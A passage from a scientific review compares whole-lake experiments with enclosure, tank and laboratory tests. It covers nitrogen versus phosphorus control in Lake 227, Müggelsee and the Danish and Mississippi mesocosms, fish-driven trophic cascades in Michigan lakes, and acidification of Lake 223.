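Higgins, Paterson and colleagues (2018), in *Biological Nitrogen Fixation Prevents the Response of a Eutrophic Lake*, extended the record to 2013, nearly 25 years after the last addition of nitrogen fertilizer. Algae had still not declined and were about 20 times as abundant as in four untreated lakes nearby. They found that in 2011, fixation supplied 72 to 86 percent of the nitrogen that entered the lake's upper layer between May and October.

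That percentage covers only nitrogen entering from outside. Algae also reuse a larger amount of nitrogen already in the lake. Schindler explained in 2012 that fixation met only a small part of the algae's needs in any one year. As with carbon, the lake built up a stock from what sank and came back each year, and after several years the stock and the new supply together met the algae's needs. A one-summer test can show only the first year's contribution.

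Schindler imagined lake scientists who knew nothing of the experiment visiting Lake 227 in midsummer and running the standard bottle tests. They would find an extreme shortage of nitrogen and recommend cutting the nitrogen supply, even though nobody had added nitrogen to the lake for 22 years.

The experiment was apparently still running in 2025. *Eutrophication and Warming Drive Algal Community Shifts in Synchronised Time Series* (Garner, Taranu and colleagues, 2025) described the additions as ongoing that July, and the lake's operator writes on an undated IISD page, *Harmful algal blooms*, that it has continued to add phosphorus. Neither source confirms that the 2026 season went ahead. Stopping the additions would also be informative, because the mud has stored enough reactive phosphorus that it may keep releasing it into the water (O'Connell, Ansems and colleagues, 2020, *Changes in sedimentary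 phosphorus burial following artificial eutrophication of Lake 227*).

### The critics and Schindler's answers

William Lewis and Wayne Wurtsbaugh argued in 2008 that the case for controlling only phosphorus had weakened. Part of their evidence was a graph of early results from six fertilized lakes at the Experimental Lakes Area. Lakes that received both nitrogen and phosphorus had more chlorophyll than a lake that received only phosphorus, and chlorophyll also seemed to have risen in the southwest basin of Lake 226, which received nitrogen without phosphorus.

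Schindler objected that the graph covered only 1973 to 1976. For two of the lakes, that period included years before or after fertilization. For the others, it covered mostly the first years of fertilization, before fixation could have built up a stock of nitrogen. Lake 261, the one that received only phosphorus, also received much less of it. He blamed the rise in Lake 226 on the leaking curtain, and added that researchers had used nitrogen isotopes to trace leakage around a similar curtain in another lake.

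These are good objections to the graph, but Schindler also had two better tests of what each nutrient does by itself. In Lake 261, nitrogen and algae at least doubled over four years in which only phosphorus was added. In Lake 302, the team added nitrogen to the north basin as nitric acid for six years, while the south basin received sulphuric acid. Nitrate built up in the north basin to several hundred micrograms per litre, but chlorophyll stayed about the same in both.

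He was less convincing about Lake Magnusjaure in northern Sweden, where algae increased several-fold after researchers added nitrogen alone. He suggested that natural variation or phosphorus contamination in the fertilizer might explain the increase, but had no evidence for either. He also conceded that nobody had added phosphorus alone to a clean lake for long enough to see the full response. Lake 227 cannot show that response, because the team added nitrogen to it for 21 years before stopping.

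Small experiments supplied a much larger body of evidence for nitrogen. In 2007 James Elser and colleagues published a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) of nutrient experiments in fresh water, in the sea and on land. In lake water, adding both nitrogen and phosphorus almost always produced more algae than adding either alone. Schindler replied that the average experiment had lasted seven days. Over seven days, extra nitrogen helps any algae that are short of it, including those in Lake 227 in midsummer. Combining hundreds of such experiments does not make up for their short length, because they all leave out the years of fixation and recycling.

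A harder criticism for Schindler relied on evidence from his own lake. Thad Scott and Mark McCarthy pointed out in 2010 that nitrogen in Lake 227 had been declining slowly since the fertilizer stopped, despite the extra fixation. They argued that fixation might not replace a lake's missing nitrogen within the time that matters to managers. Paerl (2016) describes the mechanism critics have in mind. Bacteria turn nitrate back into nitrogen gas (denitrification), which escapes to the air, while phosphorus collects in the mud and keeps returning to the water. A lake could then remain short of nitrogen indefinitely.

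Total nitrogen did fall, from about 1,200 micrograms per litre to about 800. But 800 is close to the level in the early 1970s, when the team was adding more nitrogen than the algae could use, and the algae had not declined by 2013. Schindler called the claim of large denitrification losses in Lake 227 unsubstantiated. He was probably right about that lake, though the critics' account fits other waters better. In the reservoirs studied in *N2 fixation exceeds internal nitrogen loading as a phytoplankton nutrient source* (Scott and Grantz, 2013), nitrogen fixation had gone on for years or decades without ending the seasonal nitrogen shortage.

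### Lake Müggelsee

The critics' best whole-lake record comes from Müggelsee, a lake of 7.3 square kilometres in Berlin. Nutrient supply from the River Spree fell steeply after the 1980s, partly because the river became cleaner and partly because its flow nearly halved. Shatwell and Köhler (2018) analysed 37 years of samples, taken every week or two, in *Decreased nitrogen loading controls summer cyanobacterial blooms without promoting nitrogen-fixing taxa*. Nitrogen supply fell by 79 percent and phosphorus supply by 69 percent. Nitrogen in the lake fell immediately, but phosphorus stayed high for about 20 years because the mud released it every summer.

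The total volume of algae fell by 76 percent and that of cyanobacteria by 89 percent. The share of nitrogen-fixing species in the algae fell from 36 to 14 percent, although they should have taken over in summer as nitrogen ran short if Müggelsee had behaved like Lake 227. Estimated fixation stayed at about 0.8 grams per square metre a year, far below the losses to denitrification and burial in the mud. Schindler had cited an earlier study by Köhler and colleagues of a shallow German lake, evidently Müggelsee, in which the midsummer fixers had not declined, but 13 more years of data showed a decline.

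Both nitrogen and phosphorus fell in Müggelsee, so the record does not show the effect of cutting nitrogen alone. Shatwell and Köhler compared seasons to separate their effects. The lake had about four times as much algae per microgram of phosphorus in spring as in summer, and about twice as much per milligram of nitrogen in summer as in spring. A scarce nutrient should support more algae per gram than a plentiful one, so they concluded that phosphorus limited the algae in spring and nitrogen did so in summer. Their claim that cutting phosphorus alone would have worked less well rests on this inference, which is reasonable, but Müggelsee has no second basin in which to test it.

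### The Danish tanks

Two experiments reported in 2025 did what Müggelsee could not, and removed nitrogen while keeping phosphorus. Both lasted far longer than seven days.

Jeppesen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental evidence of the role of nitrogen for eutrophication in shallow lakes*, used 24 outdoor steel tanks at Aarhus University's site in central Jutland. Each is 1.9 metres wide and 1.5 metres deep, and contains mud, plants, plankton and sticklebacks. Groundwater flows through continuously, staying about 80 days, and paddles keep it mixed. Since 2003, half the tanks have received extra nitrogen and phosphorus and half only the groundwater. In each half, four tanks are kept at normal temperature, four are warmed to match a climate projection, and four are warmed by 50 percent more than that projection.

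In June 2018, after 15 years of heavy nutrient additions, the researchers stopped adding nitrogen for one year but kept adding phosphorus. Nitrogen in the water fell faster than dilution could explain, and nitrate dropped to the level in the tanks that received no added nutrients. Photosynthesis and respiration also fell to about the same rates as in those tanks. These changes reversed when the researchers resumed adding nitrogen.

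In their abstract, Jeppesen and colleagues also list reduced algal biomass among the major effects, but the tests they report give weaker support for it. They compared the change in chlorophyll, their measure of algae, between the fed and unfed tanks (a before-after-control-impact test). Stopping the nitrogen lowered chlorophyll significantly only under extreme warming, where it did not recover when the nitrogen returned. At the other two temperatures, chlorophyll was lowest in the year without added nitrogen, but the drop was not significant. With four tanks in a group, such a test could easily miss a real decline of moderate size, so the result for algae is best read as uncertain.

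The tanks also kept receiving about 207 milligrams of nitrogen per square metre a week from the groundwater. That is nearly 11 grams a year, more than Lake 227 received in fertilizer even in the early 1970s. The tanks therefore still received about 8.6 grams of nitrogen per gram of phosphorus from both sources, slightly more than algae need. The treatment took away a large surplus and left a roughly balanced supply. Jeppesen and colleagues acknowledge that the effects might have been stronger with less nitrogen in the groundwater. They also found no sign that fixation had made up for the missing nitrogen, which is unsurprising if the supply was still close to balanced.

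### The Mississippi enclosures

In a conference talk, *Nitrogen reduction rapidly reverses eutrophication in shallow phosphorus-rich lakes and reservoirs*, Scott, Andersen and colleagues (2025) reported a clearer effect on algae. They used enclosures open to the air above and the mud below, and added 1.3 grams of phosphorus per square metre a year to every enclosure for five years. For the first four years they also added nitrogen at one of four rates, from 1.3 to 64 grams, and in the fifth they added none. Chlorophyll fell by 50 to 70 percent, in proportion to the fall in nitrogen.

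This is almost certainly the experiment that began in 2019 at the University of Mississippi Field Station, since the researchers and doses match. Andersen, Taylor and colleagues (2025) describe its first three years in *Nitrogen fixation may not alleviate stoichiometric imbalances that limit primary production*. They anchored 12 plastic cylinders, each three metres wide and holding about 17 cubic metres, in three small ponds. At the lowest nitrogen dose, the algae got between half and three quarters of their nitrogen from fixation. Even so, chlorophyll at that dose averaged 16 micrograms per litre in 2021, compared with 71 at the highest dose.

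They had proposed in advance that fixation might correct the nitrogen shortage within months, within a few years, or over decades if at all. In the first two cases, nitrogen and algae would have risen at the low doses. Neither did, and fixed nitrogen did not carry over from one year to the next. The third case includes both a correction that takes decades and one that never comes, and a three-year experiment cannot distinguish them. The difference hardly matters for the enclosures, but in a lake it determines whether Schindler or his critics are right.

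Measurements on the mud help explain why nitrogen did not build up. Hoke, Andersen and colleagues took mud cores in August 2021 for *The effects of variable nutrient stoichiometry on biogeochemical processes* (2025). The mud was gaining nitrogen from the air at the two lower doses and losing it to the air at the two higher doses. This supports the critics' point that nitrogen losses grow with the supply.

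As in Lake 227, chlorophyll may mislead here, because some of the 50 to 70 percent could be algae that had become paler rather than fewer. Paleness probably doesn't explain all of it, though. *Phytoplankton Community Composition Response to N:P Stoichiometry in Shallow Hypereutrophic Lake Ecosystems* (Andersen, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) reports microscope counts of algae over one growing season, which were also significantly higher at the two highest nitrogen doses. Those enclosures also had more cyanobacteria, including kinds that produce toxins, whereas green algae mostly dominated at the low doses. In Lake 227, by contrast, cyanobacteria had increased when nitrogen was reduced.

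Another weakness is that Scott and colleagues stopped adding nitrogen to every enclosure at once. The fifth year can only be compared with the unfertilized ponds outside, so it would be hard to rule out an unusual summer that affected fertilized water more than clear water. They combined their results with a national lake survey and estimated that cutting nitrogen could reverse eutrophication in over a million American lakes, which is a large claim to base on 12 cylinders in three ponds.

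One result supports Schindler: total phosphorus in the enclosures rose after the nitrogen additions stopped, although the phosphorus dose had not changed. Phosphate rose in the Danish tanks too. Schindler had warned in 2012 that this could happen, because nitrate near the mud helps to hold phosphorus there. Another possible reason is that fewer algae take up less phosphorus.

### How long is a year?

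The usual objection to a tank experiment is that it is too short, but the length of an experiment also depends on how fast the system changes. For anything that leaves only with the water, the natural unit is the residence time. If a nutrient stops arriving, the fraction left after a time t is

e^(−t/T)

where T is the residence time. The Danish tanks hold water for 80 days, so a year is 365 / 80 = 4.6 residence times, and about 1 percent of the original nutrient would remain. In Lake 227, with a residence time of about four years, 78 percent would remain after one year. The lake needs 4.6 × 4, or some 18 years, to get down to 1 percent.

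By this measure, the Danish and Lake 227 tests were both long enough. By 2013, Lake 227 had gone without nitrogen fertilizer for nearly 25 years. Flushing alone would have cut the lake's nitrogen from 1,200 to about 100 micrograms per litre in the first ten years, but the concentration never fell below about 800. Streams and rain supplied some of the difference, but most of it must have come from fixation and nitrogen that the mud returned.

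Scaling by residence time works only for flushing. Algae divide every day or two in both the tank and the lake, and the mud changes over years whatever the residence time. Nitrogen-fixing cyanobacteria bloom once a summer, so 4.6 residence times include one bloom season in the tank and 18 in the lake. A year was long enough to wash the old nitrogen out of the tank, but it included only one season in which fixation could replace it.

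More summers might not have helped the tanks much, because they also lose fixed nitrogen quickly. Suppose that cyanobacteria fix F grams of nitrogen per square metre a year in water z metres deep, and that nitrogen leaves only with the outflow. The concentration then settles at

C = F × T / z

With F at 1 gram, nitrogen would reach about 900 micrograms per litre in Lake 227, where water stays four years and the average depth is 4.4 metres. It would reach about 220 in a Danish tank, where water stays 0.22 years and is about one metre deep. The formula ignores sinking and denitrification, so its closeness to the 800 measured in the lake is partly luck. But it shows why the same rate of fixation can sustain a bloom in one place and make little difference in another. Welch (2009) made the same point in practical terms: asking which nutrient to cut assumes that water stays long enough for nitrogen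 fixers to grow.

### Layered lakes and mixed lakes

Müggelsee has an average depth of 4.9 metres, slightly more than Lake 227, so the idea that phosphorus controls deep lakes and nitrogen shallow ones does not explain the disagreement. The two lakes differ in residence time and in how often they mix. Lake 227 is small and stays layered all summer. Wind reaches the whole of Müggelsee, and since 2004 half of its layered periods have lasted six hours or less.

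In a layered lake, phosphorus released by the mud stays in the bottom water until autumn, so the algae above depend on phosphorus from outside the lake. The bottom water also lacks the oxygen that bacteria need to turn ammonium from dead algae into nitrate. Denitrification, in which other bacteria turn nitrate into gas, therefore cannot happen, and most of the nitrogen stays in the lake. In a mixed lake, phosphorus from the mud reaches the algae in summer, when nitrogen is scarce. Oxygen also reaches the mud, so bacteria there can make nitrate and others can turn it into gas.

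Schindler's team had also found that its own enclosures produced blooms of nitrogen-fixing cyanobacteria like those in its lakes only when the water was layered, which kept nitrogen from the mud out of the sunlit water. The paddles in the Danish tanks prevented this layering.

The phosphorus dose also differs. Lake 227 received about 0.5 grams per square metre a year, and algae need about 3.5 grams of nitrogen to match that. The highest nitrogen fixation recorded there was 2.1 grams. Fixation and recycling could plausibly make up that shortfall, but hardly the one in Mississippi, where 1.3 grams of phosphorus required about 9 grams of nitrogen. Müggelsee received between 2 and 6 grams of phosphorus.

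The tank results differ from those of Lake 227, but they match fairly well the results from a lake that resembles the tanks. This makes it less likely that the tank results are artefacts of size. It also suggests that Lake 227, a small, layered, slowly flushed lake with a modest dose of phosphorus, may be a poor guide to lakes of a different kind. According to the University of Alberta's *Scientists urge governments to decrease phosphorus inputs to reduce algal blooms* (2016), Schindler's side could still point to only one long-term study of reducing nitrogen alone. The missing test is a nitrogen cut, with phosphorus left alone, in a whole shallow lake for ten years or more. IGB, the Berlin institute that monitors Müggelsee, quotes Shatwell as saying that his results should be reason enough to try it.

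Much of the money at stake is for brackish water, where neither the lake experiment nor the tank experiments apply directly. Schindler cites an estimate that controlling both nitrogen and phosphorus in the Baltic Sea, as European law requires, would cost 3.1 billion euros, 7 to 15 times the 0.21 to 0.43 billion for controlling phosphorus alone. He does not say what period these costs cover.

Schindler's best evidence that controlling phosphorus alone might be enough in estuaries comes from the Stockholm Archipelago. After Swedish sewage plants began removing phosphorus, chlorophyll fell from 30 to about 16 micrograms per litre in the early 1970s, although the algae showed every sign of lacking nitrogen. Schindler and colleagues still advised caution about estuaries, where a shortage of iron or molybdenum might limit nitrogen fixation. Those who want to control both nutrients also argue, as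 Shatwell and Köhler summarize, that a lake receiving less phosphorus uses less nitrogen, and rivers carry the surplus to coasts where nitrogen may be in short supply.

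## Fish, grazers and algae: enclosures compared with whole lakes

The pike in Lake 227 reduced its algae without any cut in phosphorus, an effect that an experiment without large fish could easily miss.

Phosphorus supply explains much of the difference in algae between lakes, but lakes with similar supplies can still differ considerably. Carpenter, Kitchell and Hodgson (1985), in *Cascading Trophic Interactions and Lake Productivity*, proposed that fish account for part of the remaining difference.

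### From bass to algae

Largemouth bass eat minnows and other small fish. Minnows hunt by sight and take the largest zooplankton first, so where they are plentiful they remove *Daphnia*, a water flea a millimetre or two long, and leave smaller animals such as rotifers. *Daphnia* can dominate the zooplankton where bass keep minnows scarce.

*Daphnia* matters because it is a large grazer, and large grazers filter more water and eat a wider range of algae than small ones. It also multiplies quickly when food is plentiful, and it keeps much of the phosphorus it eats in its body instead of returning it to the water. Adding bass should therefore reduce the algae, and removing bass should increase them.

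Fish affect algae more by changing the size of the grazers than by changing their total weight. In a study of several Michigan lakes, Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2001), in *Trophic Cascades, Nutrients, and Lake Productivity*, found no significant relation between the weight of plankton-eating fish and the total weight of crustacean zooplankton. But lakes with more of these fish had less *Daphnia* and shorter crustaceans on average. Measuring only the total weight of zooplankton could therefore miss the cascade.

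### The fish exchange of 1985

Peter, Paul and Tuesday Lakes are small lakes in the Upper Peninsula of Michigan. Bass dominated Peter and Paul Lakes, while Tuesday Lake had minnows and no bass. In 1985 researchers moved most of the bass from Peter Lake to Tuesday Lake and moved minnows the other way. They left Paul Lake alone as the reference.

Tuesday Lake changed as the team had predicted. Large grazers that had been rare became dominant, and both the amount of algae and their rate of photosynthesis fell. In Peter Lake, the experiment did not go as planned. The team had removed 90 percent of the bass and added 49,601 minnows, which immediately began eating the large zooplankton. According to Carpenter, Cole and colleagues in *Trophic Cascades in Lakes*, this lasted about two weeks. By the end of the first month, nearly all the minnows had crowded into beaver channels at the edge of the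 lake to escape the remaining bass. There they slowly starved, and birds ate many of them.

The theory predicted that large grazers in Peter Lake would become rarer and that algae would increase as a result. With the minnows in hiding, large grazers became more common instead. *Regulation of Lake Primary Productivity by Food Web Structure* (Carpenter, Kitchell and colleagues, 1987) reported that algae still increased, because green algae that form jelly-like colonies, which grazers have trouble eating, became more abundant. If the team had measured only chlorophyll, it would have counted Peter Lake as a success for the theory.

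The team later checked 32 specific predictions from its grant proposals for the whole-lake work. The results confirmed 16 and contradicted 15, and one was unclear. Some predictions failed because of how the fish behaved. An enclosure stocked with minnows and no bass would probably have given the textbook result, because the minnows would have had no reason to hide and nowhere to go.

### Seven years of fish and fertilizer

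The next experiment tested whether a cascade still works in a heavily fertilized lake, the kind where managers most need to reduce algae. In 1991 the team removed the remaining bass from Peter Lake by electric shock, angling and finally rotenone, a fish poison, then stocked the lake with minnows. This time the minnows had no bass to avoid and kept eating large zooplankton for years. The western basin of nearby Long Lake kept its bass.

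For two summers the team only measured. From 1993 to 1997 it added liquid nitrogen and phosphorus fertilizer to both lakes from June to August, with enough nitrogen to keep phosphorus the scarcer nutrient. The table gives the total phosphorus supply, natural and added, in milligrams per square metre per day:

| Summer | Peter Lake (minnows) | West Long Lake (bass) | Paul Lake (reference) |
|---|---|---|---|
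| 1991 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.27 |
| 1992 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| 1993 | 3.1 | 4.1 | 0.31 |
| 1994 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 0.41 |
| 1995 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.40 |
| 1996 | 6.1 | 6.3 | 0.35 |
| 1997 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 0.28 |

Over three months, the 1996 rate comes to about 0.56 grams per square metre, close to the yearly dose in Lake 227. West Long Lake received slightly more phosphorus than Peter Lake in every fertilized summer, so the dose cannot explain why it had less algae.

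At similar doses, Peter Lake had about three times as much chlorophyll per square metre as West Long Lake and about six times as much photosynthesis. In a regression on all the lakes and years, chlorophyll rose roughly with the square root of the phosphorus supply, so tripling it would take about ten times as much phosphorus. By that measure, the difference in fish affected chlorophyll about as much as a tenfold difference in phosphorus would.

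The sixfold difference in photosynthesis may be partly due to water colour. West Long Lake is browner than Peter Lake, with 7 to 9 milligrams of dissolved organic carbon per litre against 4 to 6, so its algae get less light. The paper's regressions imply that an extra 3 milligrams per litre would cut photosynthesis per square metre by a factor of 1.7 to 2.8. Browner lakes also tended to have larger grazers, which makes the effects of colour and grazing hard to separate. The threefold difference in chlorophyll is more reliable because it was nearly as large per cubic metre, a measure that colour affects much less.

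Carpenter and colleagues argue that the comparison understates the effect of the fish, because water leaves Peter Lake somewhat faster, which should reduce its algae, and because a die-off of minnows in 1994 allowed *Daphnia* to return there for a time. Both points are fair, but they concern the effect of fish on algae in general and do not remove the problem of colour.

The fish also affected whether the lakes released or absorbed carbon dioxide. Like most lakes, these lakes normally release it, because bacteria break down organic matter that washes in from the land. Paul Lake released carbon dioxide in every year measured. Once fertilized, Peter Lake consistently absorbed it, and its alkaline water sped up the uptake about threefold. In West Long Lake the net flow stayed near zero, because grazing limited photosynthesis enough to cancel most of the fertilizer's effect.

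Despite the grazers, however, cyanobacteria formed visible blooms in West Long Lake every summer it was fertilized, and almost continuously in 1994. Many cyanobacteria grow in colonies that zooplankton find hard to eat. Bass could therefore cut the average amount of algae by two thirds without keeping the water clear.

### What enclosures had predicted about nutrients

Before this experiment, ecologists had three competing predictions about how fertilizer changes a cascade, and much of the evidence came from enclosures. In 1986 Donald McQueen and colleagues argued from enclosures and comparisons of lakes that grazers lose control of algae as nutrients increase. In 1991 James Elser and Charles Goldman concluded from experiments in containers of under 100 litres that grazers have the most effect at intermediate nutrient levels. In 1992 Orlando Sarnelle used a simple mathematical model to predict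 that grazers would hold algae down at every nutrient level, so the difference in algae between lakes with and without grazers would widen as nutrients rose.

The lakes followed Sarnelle's prediction, although the Michigan team had expected the pattern that Elser and Goldman described. Algae rose steeply with phosphorus in Peter Lake and stayed much lower in West Long Lake at every dose.

A basic version of such a model shows why. Let A be the amount of algae and G the number of grazers. If each grazer eats algae at a rate aA, turns a fraction c of that food into new grazers and dies at a rate m, then the grazers increase by

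(c a A − m) G

per day. They stop increasing when A = m / (ca). The nutrient supply does not appear in that expression. Extra fertilizer makes the algae grow faster, but once the grazers have caught up, the extra growth becomes more grazers and leaves the amount of algae unchanged. In a lake where minnows remove *Daphnia*, nothing takes up the extra growth, and the algae increase until they run short of nutrients or light.

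The argument depends on the grazers having time to multiply. *Daphnia* takes a week or more to mature, far longer than algae need to divide, so G barely changes in an experiment of a few days. Fertilized algae outgrow the grazers, and the experimenter reasonably concludes that grazing can't control algae in nutrient-rich water. This may be why short container experiments underestimated the effect of grazers. However, Elser and Goldman also pointed out that algae in nutrient-rich lakes are often too large or unpalatable to eat, which is true of the blooms in West Long Lake.

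Sarnelle's prediction agreed with measurements of *Daphnia* and algae in other enclosures as well as in whole lakes, so enclosures were not inherently misleading. But the enclosure results supported more than one conclusion, and without the lake data there was no good way to choose between them.

The seven years of data also provide limited evidence about the highest doses. In 1995 Jürgen Benndorf had proposed that food webs stop controlling chlorophyll at a dose somewhere between 1.4 and 5.5 milligrams of phosphorus per square metre per day. Doses exceeded that range only in the summer of 1996. The cascade held that summer, with dissolved phosphate left over in both lakes, but this does not show that it would have held for ten summers.

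### Enclosures with fish in them

Many enclosure experiments could not have shown a cascade, because they contained no fish or nobody counted the fish. McQueen and Post (1986) warned in *Enclosure Experiments* that both practices can seriously bias results. In their data, zooplankton weight fell as fish weight rose, with a correlation of 0.77. An enclosure without fish therefore tends to have far more grazers than the surrounding lake, which may make algae look easier to control than they are.

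Asit Mazumder, who later defended microcosms against Carpenter, led one of the more careful attempts to include fish. His team hung eight enclosures of about 750 cubic metres each in an Ontario lake. Each held over 400 times the volume of the median tank but about a two-hundredth of that of Peter Lake. *A comparison of lakes and lake enclosures* (Mazumder 1989) describes a design in which enclosures received nutrients, young plankton-eating fish, both or neither, so that the team could separate the effect of the fish from that of the nutrients.

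The team then compared the enclosures with lakes that had known amounts of plankton-eating fish. The fish affected the plankton in the same direction in both, but by different amounts. The enclosures would therefore have been reliable for deciding whether fish matter, but not for calculating how many to remove.

Several things could change the size of the effect. The experimenter chooses how many fish go into an enclosure, and they cannot leave. Algae, bacteria and small animals also grow on the plastic walls and take up phosphorus that drifting algae would otherwise use. Mazumder, Taylor and colleagues (1989), in *Effects of Nutrients and Grazers on Periphyton Phosphorus in Lake Enclosures*, treated this growth as a complication that enclosures share with the shores of real lakes. The lakes in the comparison may also have differed from the enclosures, and from one another, in more than their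 fish. Nobody had altered the lakes' fish for the comparison, so it cannot show how much of the mismatch came from the enclosures' smaller size.

The effect of *Daphnia* on other zooplankton can also be compared at small and large scales. *Daphnia* eats single-celled protozoans and competes with rotifers for algae. Vaque and Pace measured both groups' growth over 24 hours in containers of lake water with and without larger zooplankton. The protozoans grew quickly alongside small zooplankton but barely grew, or declined, when *Daphnia* was dominant. Rotifers usually grew more slowly with *Daphnia* too.

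In *Trophic cascades and compensation*, Cole, Pace and Carpenter tested predictions from earlier work of this kind in three lake basins. They altered the fish to raise or lower *Daphnia* and fertilized the basins for two years. They expected protozoans and rotifers to increase less where *Daphnia* was abundant, but the groups did not all respond alike. One likely reason is compensation, in which species that *Daphnia* cannot easily eat replace the ones it can. This replacement takes many generations, so a one-day container test measures the eating correctly but will tend to overstate the lasting effect on the group as a whole.

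Similar enclosure experiments in the same lake can also give different results. Researchers ran two experiments on fish and nutrients in Little Mere, a small shallow lake in England, in 1998 and 1999. *Two mesocosm experiments investigating the control of summer phytoplankton growth* reports that grazing mattered only in 1998. In 1999 large grazers were absent even from the enclosures without fish, probably because the water already contained so many cyanobacteria that the grazers could not feed well. The enclosures started with the lake's conditions on the day the researchers closed them. If the researchers had run only one of the experiments, they could have drawn a firm conclusion about the lake that the other would have contradicted, however many enclosures they used.

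### Behaviour, new generations and food from the land

Fish in a lake can respond to a predator by leaving. Xi He and James Kitchell tested this by adding a few pike to one side of a lake that had 13 species of small fish and no fish-eating ones. Small fish began to leave that side at once, and many left the lake through its outlet stream. Over the summer, departures accounted for 50 to 90 percent of the total change in each species' combined weight. In a closed tank, the small fish could only have hidden or been eaten, and the experimenter would have attributed to predation an effect that came mostly from fear.

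Behaviour of this kind makes a cascade faster than the number of minnows eaten would suggest, since thousands of minnows can stop feeding in open water within days of a predator's arrival. It can also reverse an effect just as fast. In Peter Lake in 1985, a two-week experiment would have shown hungry minnows eating the large zooplankton, as the theory predicted, while a two-month experiment would have shown the opposite.

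The effects of fish births and deaths take longer to appear. Bass eat their own young, but in some years many survive. Because young bass feed on zooplankton, a bass lake can then briefly behave like a minnow lake. This happened in Paul Lake in 1993 and 1994 without any intervention by the researchers, and *Daphnia* biomass there fell to its lowest level of the seven years. The number of minnows in Peter Lake also varied widely from year to year. In July 1996 the team added 80 bass to the lake to change its food web. *Daphnia* increased late that summer, so a summer-long enclosure experiment would have made the introduction look successful, but the bass did not survive the winter.

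The five fertilized summers covered tens of generations of zooplankton and hundreds of generations of algae, which is good evidence that the difference between Peter and West Long Lakes was more than a passing disturbance. They covered far fewer generations of bass, so even seven years is a short experiment for the fish.

Bass also depend on food from outside the open water. Carpenter and colleagues estimate that about 70 percent of the carbon in an average adult bass in Paul Lake comes from land plants. It reaches the bass through insects and other land animals that fall into the water, and through bottom-dwelling animals that eat dead leaves. The bass can therefore eat most of the minnows without starving, and stay numerous enough to catch the next ones. This is probably part of why West Long Lake kept its large grazers for so long. A bass in a plastic bag hung in open water has no shoreline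 or lake bottom to feed from, so it would run short of food soon after eating the minnows.

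## Acid and synthetic estrogen: laboratory toxicity tests compared with whole lakes

A pollutant can starve fish by killing their prey, even if it doesn't poison the fish themselves. The laboratory toxicity tests that regulators use to set pollution limits usually cannot show this, because they test one species at a time and the experimenter feeds the fish. At the Experimental Lakes Area, researchers added acid to one whole lake and the estrogen used in birth-control pills to another. Laboratories had tested both on fish, so their results can be compared with what happened in the lakes.

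### How a toxicity test works

In the simplest test, the experimenter puts equal groups of one species into several tanks, gives each tank a different dose, leaves one tank untreated, and counts the deaths after a fixed time, often four days. The dose that kills half the fish is the median lethal concentration, or LC50. A common formula for the share of fish P that die at concentration c is

P = 1 / (1 + (LC50 / c)^h)

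where h sets how steeply deaths rise with the dose. If h is 4, half the LC50 kills 1 fish in 17. A tank of ten fish at that dose has a better than even chance of no deaths at all, so the experimenter could easily record a harmful dose as harmless. Regulators therefore usually divide a laboratory threshold by a safety factor.

Longer tests measure growth or reproduction. In *Effects of depressed pH on reproduction, growth and survival of flagfish*, Murphy kept breeding groups of flagfish, a small American fish, at five levels of acidity for 21 days. Each one-unit drop in pH means ten times as many hydrogen ions, which make water acid. The fish laid significantly fewer eggs at pH 6.0 than at 7.5, and none at lower pH. But when Murphy put eggs from untreated fish into acid water, hatching fell significantly only at pH 4.0, so in this test egg laying was about a hundred times more sensitive to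 acid than hatching.

The conditions in the tanks are deliberately good. For the estrogen tests in *Accurate Prediction of the Response of Freshwater Fish to a Mixture*, researchers kept fathead minnows in 30-litre glass aquaria with flowing water and 16 hours of light, and fed them twice a day. Such conditions make a test easy to repeat elsewhere, but they also mean that the fish are fed regardless of how the chemical would affect their prey in a lake.

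### Lake 223

By the 1970s many scientists suspected that sulphur and nitrogen from burning coal were acidifying lakes. The main guide to how acid affects fish was EIFAC's *Water Quality Criteria for European Freshwater Fish* (1968), in which a working party of European fishery scientists reviewed laboratory tests and field reports. It gave pH 5 to 9 as the range that does not kill fish directly and predicted deaths below pH 5.

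Between 1976 and 1983, David Schindler's team added sulphuric acid to Lake 223 in steps. *Long-term ecosystem stress* (Schindler, Mills and colleagues, 1985) reports that the pH fell from 6.8 to 5.0, while a National Academies review gives 6.49 for 1976 and 5.17 for 1983. The table compares the lake with the laboratory results that EIFAC and Murphy reported. The thresholds for individual species in the lake come from *Impacts of Mysis diluviana extirpation on a whole lake ecosystem* (Milling, 2020).

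| pH | Laboratory | Lake 223 |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5 | Carp sperm swim for a shorter time | No loss of fish |
| 6.0 | Burbot embryos reach their limit at the most sensitive stage; flagfish lay fewer eggs | No loss of fish |
| 5.9–5.6 | Flagfish lay no eggs at 5.5 | Fathead minnow, slimy sculpin and opossum shrimp disappear |
| Below 5.4 | No figure | No fish species reproduces |
| 5.2–5.0 | European minnows survive three days at 5.2 and die in 28 hours at 5.0 | Adult lake trout survive but starve |
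| 4.2 | Half the roach and rainbow trout die in eight days | Never this acid |

The fathead minnow disappeared at about pH 5.9, where the hydrogen ion concentration is about a fiftieth of that at pH 4.2, the level that killed half the roach and rainbow trout in laboratory tests. A tenfold safety factor on the laboratory result would have allowed pH 5.2, still far too acid for the minnow. IISD's *Restoration of Freshwater Food Webs Through Mysis Addition* reports that the lake changed at acid concentrations much lower than those directly toxic to fish in the laboratory.

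That criticism is fair for survival tests on older fish, but the tests on eggs, sperm and spawning came much closer. The EIFAC scientists had also written that good criteria should protect fish at every stage of life and take account of their food. They had too little evidence to turn this into numbers, and the pH range of 5 to 9 was easier to quote.

### Why the trout starved

The laboratory results for adult trout were roughly right, since the lake never became acid enough to kill them quickly. But the animals they ate disappeared before the trout declined. Opossum shrimp (*Mysis*), an important food for the trout, were gone by 1979, and the minnows and sculpins also vanished. The total weight of trout in the lake rose for the first six years because many young fish survived early on, then fell in the last year, so a shorter experiment would have recorded a healthy trout population.

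Two observations suggest that hunger was a large part of the problem. Mills and colleagues (2000), in *Recovery of fish populations in Lake 223 from experimental acidification*, found that the trout's growth, condition and yearly survival fell as the lake became more acid and recovered quickly once the pH rose. The trout's condition also improved as small fish became far more numerous, but the lake was becoming less acid at the same time, so the effects of hunger and poisoning cannot be fully separated.

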